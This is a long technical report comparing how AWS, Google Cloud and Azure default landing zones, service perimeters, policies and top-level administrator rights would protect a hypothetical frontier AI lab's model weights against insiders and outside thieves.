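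According to Google Cloud's *Networking*, a new virtual machine can by default reach Google Cloud's own services but not the internet or other machines in the same network. To let two machines communicate, the network team creates tags, which are labels with their own access controls, and writes a firewall rule that allows traffic between machines that have them. The workload team then applies the tags. On a training cluster, where thousands of machines exchange data constantly, the network team would have to write these rules before the first run.

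The blueprint also allows "floating" projects, which have their own network that is not connected to the rest. Google Cloud suggests them for workloads that need large blocks of addresses, which could easily include a training cluster. The rule denying outbound traffic is in each network's own firewall policy, not in the policy that projects inherit from their folder, so a team that builds a separate network has to add the rule again. If the team also administers that network, network control and workload control are no longer separate.

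Companies can arrange the shared networks in two ways. The simpler one gives each stage its own network and allows no direct traffic between stages. The other adds a hub network connected to all three. Each connection carries traffic only between the hub and one stage, so anything going from development to production has to go through a firewall appliance in the hub, which allows or blocks it. Google Cloud recommends the hub for companies whose tools need a direct path to every server, such as a central system that configures them all.

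Separate networks suit the hypothetical lab better than a hub, because a hub creates a possible route from development to production and lets whoever runs the appliance open it. The evaluation team may still need to query a model in another stage, but the lab can publish that one service through a private endpoint without joining the networks. The lab should also check its office routers, since they may allow traffic from one stage to pass through the office into another.

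Neither arrangement protects files in storage, a problem that service perimeters address. Storage buckets are outside the company's network, and programs reach them through Google Cloud's interfaces. The blueprint gives every network a private endpoint to those interfaces, so a development machine can read a production bucket if its service account has permission, even though no traffic passes between the development and production networks. The interfaces also have public addresses, so someone with stolen credentials could get at the data, as Google Cloud warns.

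### How a service perimeter decides

Google Cloud's VPC Service Controls creates service perimeters. An administrator chooses which projects and networks go inside a perimeter and which services, such as Cloud Storage, it restricts. VPC Service Controls doesn't block calls to those services that stay inside the perimeter, but it blocks any that cross it unless a rule allows them. Google Cloud describes this check as independent of ordinary permissions, so a request must pass both.

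Suppose the lab draws a perimeter around its training network and the project that holds its checkpoints. A training machine then makes two requests.

**Allowed: the machine reads a checkpoint to resume a run.**

1. Google Cloud checks permissions and finds that the machine's service account may read the bucket.
2. The perimeter check finds that the machine and the bucket are both inside, so the read goes ahead.

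**Refused: a malicious insider uses the same machine to copy the checkpoint to a bucket the insider owns in a different organization.**

1. The permission check passes again. The service account may read the checkpoint, and the insider has given it permission to write to the outside bucket.
2. The perimeter check finds that the destination is outside. No rule allows the copy, so it fails.

The perimeter would also block a thief who stole an engineer's password and tried to download the checkpoint from a laptop at home, unless the lab had allowed access from that laptop or its network. AWS's rule against callers from outside the organization would not stop either of these people.

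Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* defines the two kinds of exception. An ingress rule lets a caller outside the perimeter use something inside it, and an egress rule lets a request involve something outside it.

| Caller | What the request touches | Rules needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Only resources inside | None |
| Inside | A resource outside, alone or together with one inside | Egress |
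| Outside | Only resources inside | Ingress |
| Outside | One resource inside and one outside | Ingress and egress |

"Ingress" and "egress" refer to the direction of the request, not of the data. Downloading a file from a protected bucket to an outside computer counts as ingress, even though the file is leaving. A lab that blocked all egress but wrote a broad ingress rule would still leave its weights open to download.

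Rules can be narrow. If the lab keeps its weights in a perimeter of their own, the following ingress rule lets one service account, calling from the serving project's networks, read files there:

```
- ingressFrom:
    identities:
    - serviceAccount:model-server@lab-serving.iam.gserviceaccount.com
    sources:
    - resource: projects/111111111111
  ingressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: storage.googleapis.com
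      methodSelectors:
      - method: google.storage.objects.get
    resources:
    - projects/222222222222
```

If the serving project has its own perimeter, that perimeter needs a matching egress rule. A request passes if it meets any one rule of the kind it needs, so one overly broad rule can allow requests that stricter rules exclude. Some settings are also broader than they look, such as ANY_SERVICE_ACCOUNT, which covers service accounts from any organization, not just the company's own. An egress rule can list the sources it applies to, but VPC Service Controls ignores the list unless the administrator also enables the sourceRestriction setting.

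Perimeters control access only to Google's managed services, so the firewall has to stop a machine from sending the weights to a rented server at another company. Perimeters don't fully cover metadata, such as bucket names, and they don't support every Google Cloud service. Google Cloud also warns that a route from a protected network to private.googleapis.com cancels the protection against insiders, so the blueprint sends traffic to a more restricted address.

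### The blueprint starts in dry-run mode

The blueprint initially deploys its perimeter in dry-run mode. In this mode, VPC Service Controls logs violations but lets the requests through, according to Google Cloud's *Service perimeter details and configuration*. Until the lab enforced the perimeter, the insider's copy in the example would succeed and leave a log entry.

An enforced perimeter blocks calls from the web console, from developers' own computers and from the pipeline that builds the foundation, so switching it on without preparation could stop work across the company. Google Cloud suggests starting a dry run with no exceptions, reviewing the requests logged as violations, and adding rules until no more appear. The company can then enforce the perimeter. Whoever writes the rules has to check whether each request is legitimate, or an intruder who is already inside could end up with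 an exception. Google Cloud also advises planning emergency access for changing the perimeter in case it locks the pipeline out. Anyone with that access can open the perimeter, so a lab should give it to few people.

Google Cloud recommends a single perimeter around all the service projects on the shared networks, because one perimeter is easier to manage and its purpose is to keep data from leaving the organization. Even when enforced, it does little to separate one part of the company from another. A development notebook and a production weights bucket would both be inside it, and only ordinary permissions would keep them apart.

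A lab can draw several perimeters instead. In Google Cloud's *Example migration of VPC networks into separate perimeters*, two networks each get their own perimeter, and a machine in one network can read the bucket in its own perimeter but not the bucket in the other. Separate perimeters mean more rules to maintain. A project can belong to only one perimeter, and copying files in both directions between two perimeters takes three rules. The extra work seems worthwhile for the weights of a frontier model.

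For generative AI, Google Cloud recommends, but does not require, a perimeter that restricts 17 named services, including storage and the AI platform. The list omits Compute Engine, which provides virtual machines and their disks, and a lab that trains on its own machines would want to include it. Such a lab would be safer following Google Cloud's general advice on designing perimeters, which is to protect every supported service. Since August 2026, a preview feature has also been able to flag sensitive services running outside any perimeter, according to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls release notes*.

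### The generative AI and machine learning blueprint

Google Cloud has a second blueprint, the enterprise generative AI and machine learning blueprint, for companies that build models. It builds on the foundation, reusing its networks, logging and infrastructure pipeline, and adds projects for AI work to each stage. It sets up an "interactive" environment in development, where data scientists experiment, and "operational" environments in non-production and production, where work runs through pipelines.

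A data scientist in the interactive environment works mainly in Vertex AI Workbench, Google's managed service for notebooks, which are documents where people write code and run it piece by piece. The scientist picks notebooks, buckets and other resources from a catalog of approved templates, which the scientist cannot alter. Data owners grant read access to the source data, which the scientist can copy into the environment and work on freely but cannot transfer out. The blueprint also disables file downloads from the notebooks. The scientist then trains models with Vertex AI custom training jobs, which run on machines that Google supplies and manages.

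This handles researchers' need for freedom better than AWS's sandbox accounts do, because people can work with sensitive data and change their code while the environment restricts where the data can go. The strength of that restriction depends partly on the perimeter. Google Cloud says VPC Service Controls protects both kinds of environment, but the underlying foundation starts with its perimeter in dry-run mode, so a company has to check that someone has enforced it.

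When the experiment is ready, the data scientist merges the code into a deployment branch, which starts an automated sequence:

1. Cloud Build, Google's automation service, puts the pipeline definition into storage and starts the program that runs it.
2. The pipeline fetches a container, a fixed package of software that no one can modify while it runs.
3. It copies the source data into the operational environment, then cleans and splits it.
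4. It trains the model and evaluates it.
5. If the model passes, the pipeline records it in a registry, and the company can use it to make predictions.

The model that the data scientist trained in the notebook stays in development, and the pipeline trains a new one from the reviewed code. Each stage has its own branch, so a merge into the production branch can start the training again. (Google Cloud's description is not entirely clear on this, since it also mentions choosing a non-production model and promoting it.) Retraining lets the company trace a production model to a specific version of the code and data, and it prevents anyone from substituting weights they have adjusted by hand. It costs little for a model that predicts which customers will leave, but far more for a frontier model.

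Google Cloud's architecture also separates the people who write code from those who approve it, a rule a lab could keep even if it replaced all the software. Data scientists submit the containers and pipelines, and data engineers approve them. Machine learning operations engineers submit the infrastructure code, and a separate group of DevOps engineers approves it.

The blueprint's product names are out of date. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that Vertex AI became part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, and Google Cloud was still using the new name in November.

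| Name in the blueprint | Current name |
|---|---|
| Vertex AI Workbench | Agent Platform Workbench |
| Vertex AI custom training | No exact entry; the closest are Agent Platform Serverless Training and Agent Platform Managed Training |
| Vertex AI Pipelines | Agent Platform Pipelines |
| Vertex AI Model Registry | Agent Platform Model Registry |
| Vertex AI Model Monitoring | Model Monitoring on Agent Platform |

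The technical address that perimeter rules refer to, aiplatform.googleapis.com, still appears in Google Cloud's controls for generative AI under the new product name.

The blueprint is designed for notebooks and training machines that Google runs. Its dashboard for training jobs shows processor, memory and network use for each machine, but Google Cloud does not mention the accelerators, which a frontier lab would watch most closely. Engineers at such a lab also log in to the training machines directly to find out why a run has failed. Google Cloud advises allowing that only in limited or exceptional cases, because anyone logged in to a machine can act with the permissions of its service account, which on a training machine include reading the latest checkpoint.

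## Azure: subscriptions grouped by connectivity, with AI as an ordinary workload

Unlike the AWS and Google Cloud layouts, Azure's default layout groups subscriptions by the network connections their workloads need, mainly whether they have to reach the internal network or the public internet. It has no separate group for AI workloads.

Microsoft tells companies that "you don't need a separate AI landing zone". It argues that every application needs identities, networks, security and governance, whether or not it uses AI, and that the existing landing zone covers them all. The platform team can therefore give an AI project a subscription in the usual way and let it inherit the usual rules.

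In Microsoft's sample design for an AI application, the platform team runs a firewall in the hub network that inspects the application's outbound traffic, including traffic from AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). The application's own team manages its section of the network and its private connections to services such as storage, a division that would also work for a non-AI application such as a payroll system.

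The argument is convincing for an application that calls a model. A second landing zone would need its own network, logs and administrators, and a company with hundreds of ordinary applications would gain little by duplicating them to add one more. A frontier lab can also accept that Microsoft's eight design areas cover the decisions it has to make, but it can't assume that the settings that suit a payroll system also suit 2 TB of model weights.

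### What goes in each management group

The default tree starts with an "intermediate root", a management group directly under the Entra tenant's root, with everything else below it. Microsoft's *Policy Assignments* lists the policies that a default deployment attaches to each group. Some are single rules and others are bundles of rules, which Azure calls initiatives.

| Management group | What it holds | Policies and initiatives attached directly |
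|---|---|---|
| Intermediate root | All the groups below | 17 |
| Platform | Shared services, in the next four groups | 13 |
| Platform / Identity | Directory servers that handle sign-in for older systems | 5 |
| Platform / Management | The central log store and monitoring | 1 |
| Platform / Connectivity | The hub network and its firewall | 2 |
| Platform / Security | The security team's tools | 0 |
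| Landing zones | All the company's applications, in the next three groups | 28 |
| Landing zones / Corp | Workloads connected to the corporate network | 5 |
| Landing zones / Online | Workloads that may be open to the internet | 0 |
| Landing zones / Local | Workloads on Azure Local | Not listed |
| Sandboxes | Experiments | 1 |
| Decommissioned | Canceled subscriptions | 1 |

Corp is for workloads that need to connect to the corporate network, which they do through the hub. Online is for workloads that might need a direct connection to or from the internet, and for those that need no private network. A payroll system would go in Corp and a shop's website in Online. The team can expose an Online subscription to the internet, but placing it in Online doesn't do that automatically.

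Neither group quite suits storing model weights, which need no connection to the internet and preferably none to the office network. Corp has the stricter rules, but it is meant for systems that the rest of the company can reach. Microsoft recommends grouping workloads by their security, compliance and connectivity needs, so a lab that added a separate group for weights would be following its method.

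Microsoft added the Security group in July 2025. Until then, the default deployment installed Sentinel, Microsoft's tool for analyzing security logs, on the central log store. Many customers already ran Sentinel in its own subscription, according to *A New Platform Management Group & Subscription for Security* (jtracey93msft, 2025), a post by a Microsoft employee. The new subscription starts out empty, partly so that customers can begin Sentinel's 31-day free trial when they are ready. The default deployment does turn on Defender for Cloud, which raises alerts about particular services, but a lab that wants to combine those alerts with its other logs has to set up Sentinel or a similar tool itself.

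Azure Local runs Azure services on hardware in a customer's own buildings. A later post, *New Local Management Group for ALZ & Updated Sovereign Policies for SLZ* (jtracey93msft, 2026), explains that the Local group, added in April 2026, is also meant for public cloud workloads that might later have to move to Azure Local and run there disconnected. A policy can report or block resource types that would be unavailable after the move. A lab that wanted the option of taking its models off the public cloud could use this group to avoid depending on services it would lose.

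Sandbox subscriptions have looser rules and no connection to Corp or Online. Microsoft suggests making Sandboxes the default destination for new subscriptions, which otherwise go to the tenant's root. The default deployment attaches no policies to that root, so none of the landing zone's rules apply to a subscription left there. Keeping the root free of policies also lets the platform team build a second copy of the whole tree in the same tenant and test policy changes there, which Microsoft calls the canary approach.

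A company moves a cancelled subscription to the Decommissioned management group, and Azure deletes the subscription after 30 to 60 days. A lab that retires a training subscription this way should delete the checkpoints first, because they could otherwise remain for up to two months with little monitoring.

Microsoft's *FAQ* says the basic tree takes about five minutes to deploy, or about 40 with a hub network and its gateways. The person who deploys it needs owner rights at the tenant's root, which the company can remove afterward. The deployment also makes that person an owner of the intermediate root, and therefore of every subscription below it, so removing that role is just as important for a lab.

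### How policies accumulate down the tree

Policies add up on the way down the tree. A subscription in Corp inherits the 17 assignments on the intermediate root, the 28 on Landing zones and the 5 on Corp, which makes 50. A subscription in Online inherits 45. Azure evaluates each assignment separately, and the effect depends on its type:

- Deny refuses the request.
- Audit allows the request and reports the resource as breaking the rule.
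- DeployIfNotExists adds something that is missing, such as a setting that sends logs to the central store.
- Modify changes a resource's settings, for example to turn on protection against floods of hostile traffic.

Suppose an engineer in the hypothetical lab tries to create a storage account for checkpoints that accepts unencrypted connections and connections from the public internet. In a Corp subscription, Azure rejects the request because a rule on Landing zones requires encrypted connections and a rule on Corp forbids public endpoints. If the engineer fixes only the encryption, Azure still rejects it. In an Online subscription, the corrected request succeeds and the storage account is reachable from anywhere, although a caller would still need permission to read the files.

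Corp also forbids public addresses on network interfaces and stops teams from building their own gateways to outside networks, which would bypass the hub. Its other two policies concern the private name lookups services use to find each other. By default, Corp does not limit which networks a team may link directly to its own. Microsoft's *Extra Policies and Information* describes an optional policy that allows links only to approved networks such as the hub.

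These rules reduce the number of ways into a storage account, but they don't stop someone with legitimate read access from misusing the data, because Azure Policy checks how resources are configured. If an insider who can read a checkpoint tries to copy it to a storage account in another company's tenant, the lab has to rely on its firewall and other network controls to stop the copy.

Several of the defaults would have unexpected effects at a lab:

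- A DeployIfNotExists policy on Landing zones backs up virtual machines automatically, which, as on AWS, could create extra copies of any weights on their disks. The policy can skip machines that carry a chosen tag.
- A Deny policy on Landing zones forbids privileged containers (packages of software with nearly full control of the machine they run on) in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Software that installs accelerator drivers often needs such containers, so a lab training on Kubernetes would probably need an exemption.
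- An initiative on the intermediate root turns on all available logs for the types of resource it supports. This is more generous than Google Cloud's blueprint, which leaves out the logs of who read which files. The lab should still confirm that the initiative covers its weight storage.

DeployIfNotExists and Modify policies make changes under an identity that has permission to make them. Anyone who can edit policies on a management group above the weights subscription could therefore use one to change that subscription without directly holding a role in it.

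The default set omits some rules that a lab might expect. *Extra Policies and Information* offers optional initiatives for customer-managed keys, storage, machine learning services and Azure OpenAI. Microsoft designed them for regulated industries such as finance and health and lists them all with the Audit effect, so assigning them as listed would flag a storage account without a customer-managed key but not prevent one.

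### Why Microsoft rejects groups for production, test and development

Microsoft prefers a separate subscription for each stage, all in the same management group, so one application might have three subscriptions in Corp. It advises against creating a management group for each stage, which would work like Google Cloud's stage folders.

Microsoft's *Manage application development environments in Azure landing zones* explains the reasoning with an example. A company requires storage accounts to refuse connections from public networks, but does not apply the rule in development. A team builds its application there with a publicly accessible storage account, and every test passes. When the team moves the application to an environment where the rule applies, the deployment fails and the team has to redesign the application. If the rule had also applied in development, Azure would have rejected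 the storage account when the team first tried to create it.

Microsoft also objects to the number of groups. If each of 30 workloads had its own group plus one for each of three stages, a company would have 30 × 4 = 120 groups to maintain. This argument is weaker, because a company can separate the stages without giving every workload its own groups. Google Cloud has three stage folders however many workloads it holds, and Azure would need only six stage groups, three under Corp and three under Online.

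The two clouds also differ less in practice than their diagrams suggest, since Google Cloud's blueprint starts all three stages under the same organization policies. The main difference is that Google Cloud then gives customers a convenient place to loosen those policies for development, while Microsoft tells them not to. Microsoft's advice is the better starting point for a frontier lab, because a rule that forbids public storage should cover development checkpoints as well as released models.

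Separate subscriptions still keep the stages apart. Each has its own list of people with access, and a deployment pipeline's identity can be limited to one subscription so that a mistake in a development pipeline cannot change production.

Microsoft allows several stages to share a subscription when the application can't be split, the same teams run every stage, and the same policies suit every stage. Its example is App Service, which hosts websites and lets developers release a new version by swapping it with the old one, but only within a single subscription.

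Some rules do need to differ between environments. For example, a company may want backup in production but not in testing. Microsoft suggests setting an Audit policy on the management group and letting each application team decide how to meet it. Teams can also attach stricter policies to a single subscription, but Microsoft warns that anyone with enough rights in the subscription can change or exclude those policies, or edit the tags they depend on. It advises against relying on tags in security policies. Microsoft also says nobody should permanently hold the permission to edit policies. People can request it for a limited time through a service called Privileged Identity Management.

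A lab should therefore attach the rules that protect its weights to a management group, where the subscription's own administrators cannot change them. It should also exclude the weights from the automatic backup policy by naming the group or subscription rather than by tagging machines, since anyone who could remove a machine's tag could cause Azure to copy its disks.

Sandboxes are Microsoft's one exception to uniform rules. They are for prototypes that nobody intends to release, so a lab should not use them for research on its latest model.

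### Microsoft's own additions for AI

Microsoft says AI does not need its own landing zone, but it publishes a good deal of advice on where to put AI workloads, including a template called the AI Landing Zone.

Microsoft's *AI Ready* tells companies to create separate management groups for internet-facing and internal AI workloads, so that outside users of the internet-facing workloads cannot reach internal business data. A company with an Azure landing zone already has these two groups, called Online and Corp. Microsoft tells such companies to put AI in their ordinary application subscriptions and add policies for the AI services they use. Companies without a landing zone get a simpler management group tree with the same split.

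The split suits companies whose secrets are in their internal applications. It works less well for the hypothetical lab, because the lab's public API runs on the weights it most wants to protect.

*AI Ready* also recommends copying trained models, fine-tuned models and training data to a second region, so that a regional outage does not stop the business. A lab needs to survive outages too, but every extra region adds storage that holds the weights and people who administer it. The lab could keep one well-protected second copy and leave most intermediate checkpoints in a single region, since losing a checkpoint would only mean repeating some training.

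The name of Microsoft's *AI Landing Zones* is misleading, because the template describes a ready-made application landing zone, which would normally sit inside a company's existing landing zone. One part sets up Foundry, Microsoft's service for building applications and agents on top of models. Another sets up a gateway for managing access to those models centrally. The two can be deployed together or separately. Microsoft still labels the template a preview and intends it for uses including chat, document generation and agents. Microsoft's *Design Checklist* includes questions such as whether different projects should share storage for conversation histories and uploaded documents.

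The template is consistent with the claim that AI is an ordinary workload, with one partial exception. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends using the template with the platform's shared firewall and other services, but also allows a company to deploy it alone. That option suits a company that has only one AI application on Azure, or one that wants the application "independent and isolated" from everything else it runs. In the second case, the company has in effect built a small separate landing zone for AI. A lab might do the same to isolate its weights, though a separate deployment in the same tenant would still be under the same tenant-wide administrators.

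The template covers only AI that runs on Microsoft's managed services. Microsoft has left AI on Azure infrastructure to a future version. In that setup, customers rent the machines and run the models themselves, as a frontier lab would normally do for training.

Microsoft does have separate guidance for this case. It says that Azure infrastructure "isn't the default starting point" for AI and calls it a deliberate choice for organizations with advanced requirements for control over models and the software they run on, data residency, links with scientific computing, and performance at scale. A frontier lab easily qualifies. Microsoft warns executives about the cost of idle accelerators, checkpoint storage, networks and skilled staff, and asks them to make decisions about compute, storage, networking, governance, management and security.

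In the governance area, Microsoft advises using Azure Policy to control where teams create resources and which types of machine they may rent, for example by limiting expensive virtual machines to protect the budget. A lab could use the same kind of rule for security by allowing large accelerator machines only in its training and serving subscriptions. Someone who copied model weights to a research sandbox would then find it harder to run the model there.

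The guidance supports Microsoft's claim for companies that use or adapt models, but Microsoft mostly leaves the settings to companies that train their own. The default management-group tree has a place for a lab's subscriptions, but no group with rules designed mainly to prevent unauthorized reading of model weights.

### The sovereign variant and confidential computing

The closest match to such a group is in the sovereign landing zone, a variant for customers, many of them governments, that need more control over where their data is and who can see it. Microsoft describes it as the ordinary Azure landing zone with additional policies and three more groups under Landing zones, called Public, Confidential Corp and Confidential Online. It doesn't change identity or networking.

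The confidential groups are for confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it. Ordinary encryption covers files on a disk and traffic on a network, but a program has to decrypt data in memory before using it. With confidential computing, the processor keeps a section of memory encrypted and isolated, even from the cloud provider's staff. Microsoft says the hardware also produces evidence of which software is running, a step called attestation. The data's owner can check this evidence before releasing the decryption key.

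A lab would store its model weights encrypted. When a new machine started up, it would have to prove to the key service that it was running the approved software in protected memory. The machine could decrypt the weights only after the key service had checked this proof and released the key. An administrator of the underlying server would see only encrypted memory.

Microsoft's documents differ on whether the confidential groups require this technology. Microsoft's *Sovereignty considerations for Azure landing zones*, an older description, includes policies that enforce confidential computing in those groups. A related design for financial companies allows only confidential computing resources there, according to Microsoft. In April 2026, Microsoft replaced the older policies with initiatives for three levels of control, which jtracey93msft describes:

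| Level | Aim | What the policies restrict or report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep data in chosen places | The regions that teams may use, and copying between regions |
| 2 | Encrypt stored and moving data | Services without customer-managed keys or up-to-date secure connections |
| 3 | Encrypt data in use | Machines and services without confidential computing |

Each initiative can be set to block violations or only audit them, and Microsoft still labels the initiatives as previews. A lab that adopted the sovereign variant would have to check that level 3 is set to deny before relying on it to require confidential computing. Level 1 might be just as useful to the lab, because its rule against copying storage between regions limits where weights can go. *AI Ready* recommends the opposite, replication.

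Confidential computing protects weights mainly against people who control the machine from outside, including Microsoft's own staff. It doesn't help if the approved software leaks the weights, so it offers little protection on a training cluster where researchers can run new code every day. A level 3 rule set to deny would also block any accelerator machine that lacks the feature. Microsoft's general description covers virtual machines and containers but not large accelerator clusters, so the lab would have to check what is available before putting its training subscription in a confidential group.

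Microsoft used to advise customers to consider carefully whether they needed the sovereign version. Under its newer guidance, companies can apply sovereignty workload by workload. Maurer, who helped write the guidance, says in *Digital sovereignty guidance is now part of the Cloud Adoption Framework* (2026) that companies should sort their requirements into classifications, usually three to five, and create a management group for each.

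A frontier lab could use this method even if no law requires it to keep data in a particular country. It could make "model weights" a classification with its own group, and in that group forbid public endpoints and copying between regions and require customer-managed keys. Its other AI projects could remain in Corp and Online as ordinary workloads.

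## Whether weights belong in the company-wide cloud organization

All three default layouts put a boundary around each isolation unit, but they also let someone higher in the organization cross it. An ordinary company wants this, because someone has to be able to repair an account after its owner leaves. For a lab guarding 2 TB of weights, this access may be a reason to keep the weights out of the company's main cloud organization, and published advice conflicts on whether to do so. A lab could keep the weights there and reduce central administrators' rights, put the weights in a separate organization, or move them out of the general cloud altogether.

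### Who can reach a weights account on AWS

Even if the hypothetical lab keeps its weights in a dedicated landing-zone account with a short list of readers, several people not on the list can still access it.

The root user and the administrator user of the management account have full access by default to everything in the landing zone, according to AWS's *Service integration accounts*. Their usual way in is a role, which on AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. When Control Tower creates an account, it takes over a role there named AWSControlTowerExecution, and AWS says this role must be present in every enrolled account. AWS also explains how a program in the management account can take on the role and configure the account with it. An administrator who wanted the weights would do much the same:

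1. Sign in to the management account and take on the execution role in the weights account.
2. Use the role's administrative permissions to read the bucket, or to rewrite a bucket policy that stands in the way.
3. Get permission to use the encryption key as well, if the lab encrypted the weights with a customer-managed key.

Service control policies offer limited protection here. They don't bind the management account, but the execution role belongs to the weights account, so a policy that denies reading the weights bucket would bind an administrator who came in through the role. However, the same administrator can detach the policy first. AWS notes that switching off this type of policy detaches every such policy in the organization at once, and that the company then has to reattach them by hand. The policy still forces an extra step that leaves a record, which is useful if the alert goes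 to people outside the platform team. Service control policies also don't restrict service-linked roles, through which AWS's own services act in an account.

If the lab unenrolls the account, AWS removes the execution role, but other ways to access the account remain. The management account controls who may sign in to which account, so an administrator there can assign themselves access. According to AWS, once a company enables trusted access, Control Tower can create roles, manage resources and read data in every account of the organization, including unenrolled ones.

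The audit account can also reach the weights, because Control Tower gives it two roles in each managed account, one with administrator permissions and one called read-only. The read-only role lets the audit account read the files in S3 buckets across the whole organization, including the lab's checkpoints, whereas AWS's standard policy for security audits shows only metadata. Only Lambda functions can start the chain of roles, so the lab has to worry about anyone who can install a function in the audit account and attach the right role to it.

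According to AWS's *Administrative role*, the Landing Zone Accelerator's pipeline also uses a role with administrative privileges in each account it manages. AWS recommends reusing the execution role, but gives a sample trust rule for companies that prefer a custom role. The sample trusts the whole management account rather than only the pipeline's identity, so that account's administrators can decide who else may use the role. A lab that writes its own role should name the pipeline's identity in the rule.

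### Who can reach it on Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud, the equivalent power comes from roles at the top of the resource hierarchy. According to Google Cloud, an Organization Administrator can grant any other role in the organization. That administrator could therefore give themselves permission to read the bucket that holds the weights, and then read it. The blueprint's default logs would record the grant but not the read. The super administrator of the company's Cloud Identity account can appoint Organization Administrators.

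The Terraform service accounts in the seed project have similar reach, and an engineer can use it by merging a change into the foundation's code, without signing in as one of them. Google Cloud also tells companies to plan emergency access for a "foundation pipeline administrator", who can alter the pipeline's project and code repository directly if the automation breaks down. As one safeguard, it suggests having one person hold the emergency password and another hold the second login factor, which would cost a lab almost nothing.

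Azure's top administrators are the Global Administrators of the Entra tenant. Even if they have no access to a given subscription, they can give it to themselves, as Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes. Microsoft's *Recommendations for using subscriptions and management groups* explains that turning on a single switch in the directory's settings makes the person a User Access Administrator at the root, with permission to assign roles in every subscription and management group of the tenant. They can then assign themselves a role that can read storage. Microsoft tells administrators to remove the elevated access when they have finished.

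*Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited* repeats a 2020 warning about the elevated access switch, which Microsoft built for emergencies. A company that fails to protect its Global Administrators could lose control of both its Azure subscriptions and its Office 365 data. At many companies, the Global Administrators are the people who look after email and staff accounts. If a lab keeps its weights in Azure on the same tenant as Office 365, those administrators are two steps away from the weights.

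| Cloud | Who has the reach | Route to the weights | What the lab can cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Administrators of the management account | Execution role, or central control of sign-in | The role, by unenrolling the account; control of sign-in stays |
| AWS | Anyone who can install functions in the audit account | Administrator and read-only roles in each managed account | The roles, if the lab leaves the security-roles integration off |
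| AWS | The accelerator's pipeline | Administrative role in each managed account | The role, if the lab manages the account separately |
| Google Cloud | Organization Administrators | Grant themselves any role | The number of holders |
| Google Cloud | Terraform service accounts and those who control the pipeline | Rights that they inherit from the top | The rights, if the lab moves them down to other folders |
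| Azure | Global Administrators | Elevate access, then assign themselves a role | The number of holders |
| Azure | The person or identity that deployed the landing zone | Owner of the intermediate root | The role, after deployment |

A company could easily forget the deployer's role in the last row, because nothing stops working if it stays.

### RAND's five levels

How much of this a lab should worry about depends on the attacker. RAND (2024), whose report drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted the security of model weights into five levels by the attacker that a lab could probably stop:

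- Security level 1 (SL1): amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take whatever opportunities they find.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of the world's leading hacking institutions, most of them run by states.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, spending years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Few commercial cloud customers plan for an opponent like that. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs had nearly finished SL2 and were moving toward SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. The estimate was informal, and labs don't publish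 enough for outsiders to check it.

### Keeping the weights inside, with fewer people above them

AWS's *Multiple organizations* says most customers do best with one production organization and another for testing. In a single organization, central policies apply to every account automatically, and the security team has one set of logs to watch. A weights account outside that organization starts with neither, and a small team has to rebuild both.

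Rebuilding in a second organization gives a lab more chances to misconfigure policies and to create extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists both among the ways attackers bypass a company's main security system.

Somebody also has to administer the second organization. Its management account, Organization Administrator or Global Administrator has the same powers as the first one's. Separation changes who holds those powers, and perhaps how many people do, but a lab could make the same changes within its existing organization.

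On AWS, the lab would run nothing in the management account and restrict access to it to three or four people. It would remove the weights account from Control Tower's enrollment and the accelerator's configuration, and alert a separate team whenever anyone changes a policy or sign-in assignment that affects the weights account. On Azure, it would keep very few Global Administrators, give them dedicated accounts, and treat any use of the access switch as an emergency.

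Google Cloud requires more rearranging. Folders inherit the rights that the Terraform accounts hold at the organization level, and grants on a folder can't remove them. The lab has to either move those rights down to each of the other folders or write a deny policy that names the accounts. Either way, it then has to build a separate pipeline for the weights folder. An enforced service perimeter that excludes the foundation pipeline would also help, as long as few people can edit it.

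I think securing weights within the company-wide cloud organization is a serious option, and it might be the best use of the next six months for a lab still working toward SL3. Its weakness is that it depends on that organization staying well maintained while being used for many other things.

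## Storing weights: accounts, keys and access logs

Whichever cloud organization the hypothetical lab chooses, it has to put its 2 TB of weights in an isolation unit that inherits a set of rules. The default layouts sort these units into groups such as production, development, Corp, Online and Sandbox, none of which is an obvious place for the file the lab most needs to protect.

### Why stage and connectivity misplace the newest model

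Suppose the lab's API serves a model released in March while its cluster trains the successor. On Google Cloud, the March model would sit in the production folder, where a company usually allows the fewest people and exceptions. The successor's checkpoints would sit in the development folder, because researchers are still changing the training code. A thief would rather have the successor, since anyone can already pay to use the March model and competitors may have matched it. Both folders start under the same organization policies, but a company is more likely to loosen the rules for development.

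On Azure, neither Corp nor Online quite suits weight storage. Stored weights would probably go in Corp with internal systems such as payroll, while the copies that answer customers' requests would go in Online because the API is public. Identical copies of the weights would then have different rules, and fewer rules would apply to the copy that is more exposed to the public.

AWS comes closest to what the lab needs because it groups accounts by function, and storing weights is a function. But its sample layout would put the weights account in the Workloads unit with everything else the business runs.

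### Sorting by sensitivity

The alternative is to group resources by how much harm their theft would do. One branch of the tree would hold everything from which someone could rebuild a current model, including checkpoints, finished weights and lower-precision copies. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, which applies to all AI systems, supports this idea in general terms. It recommends restricting sensitive data by clearance level, isolating sensitive infrastructure on the network, and limiting who may start or modify training.

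The providers leave sorting by sensitivity to the teams that own the workloads. Google Cloud, for example, leaves customers to decide on extra logging for each service and environment. An early version of its blueprint logged all access to data by default, but Google reversed this after customers received surprisingly large bills. eeaton, writing on the blueprint's public code repository, wants the setting removed altogether, arguing that the decision should depend on each workload's data and legal obligations.

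That reasoning holds for an enterprise, which may have customer records in hundreds of applications. The platform team can't know in advance which will hold confidential data, and a branch for sensitive data would soon contain most of the company's applications. Stage and connectivity are also easier to determine, since an application either faces the internet or doesn't.

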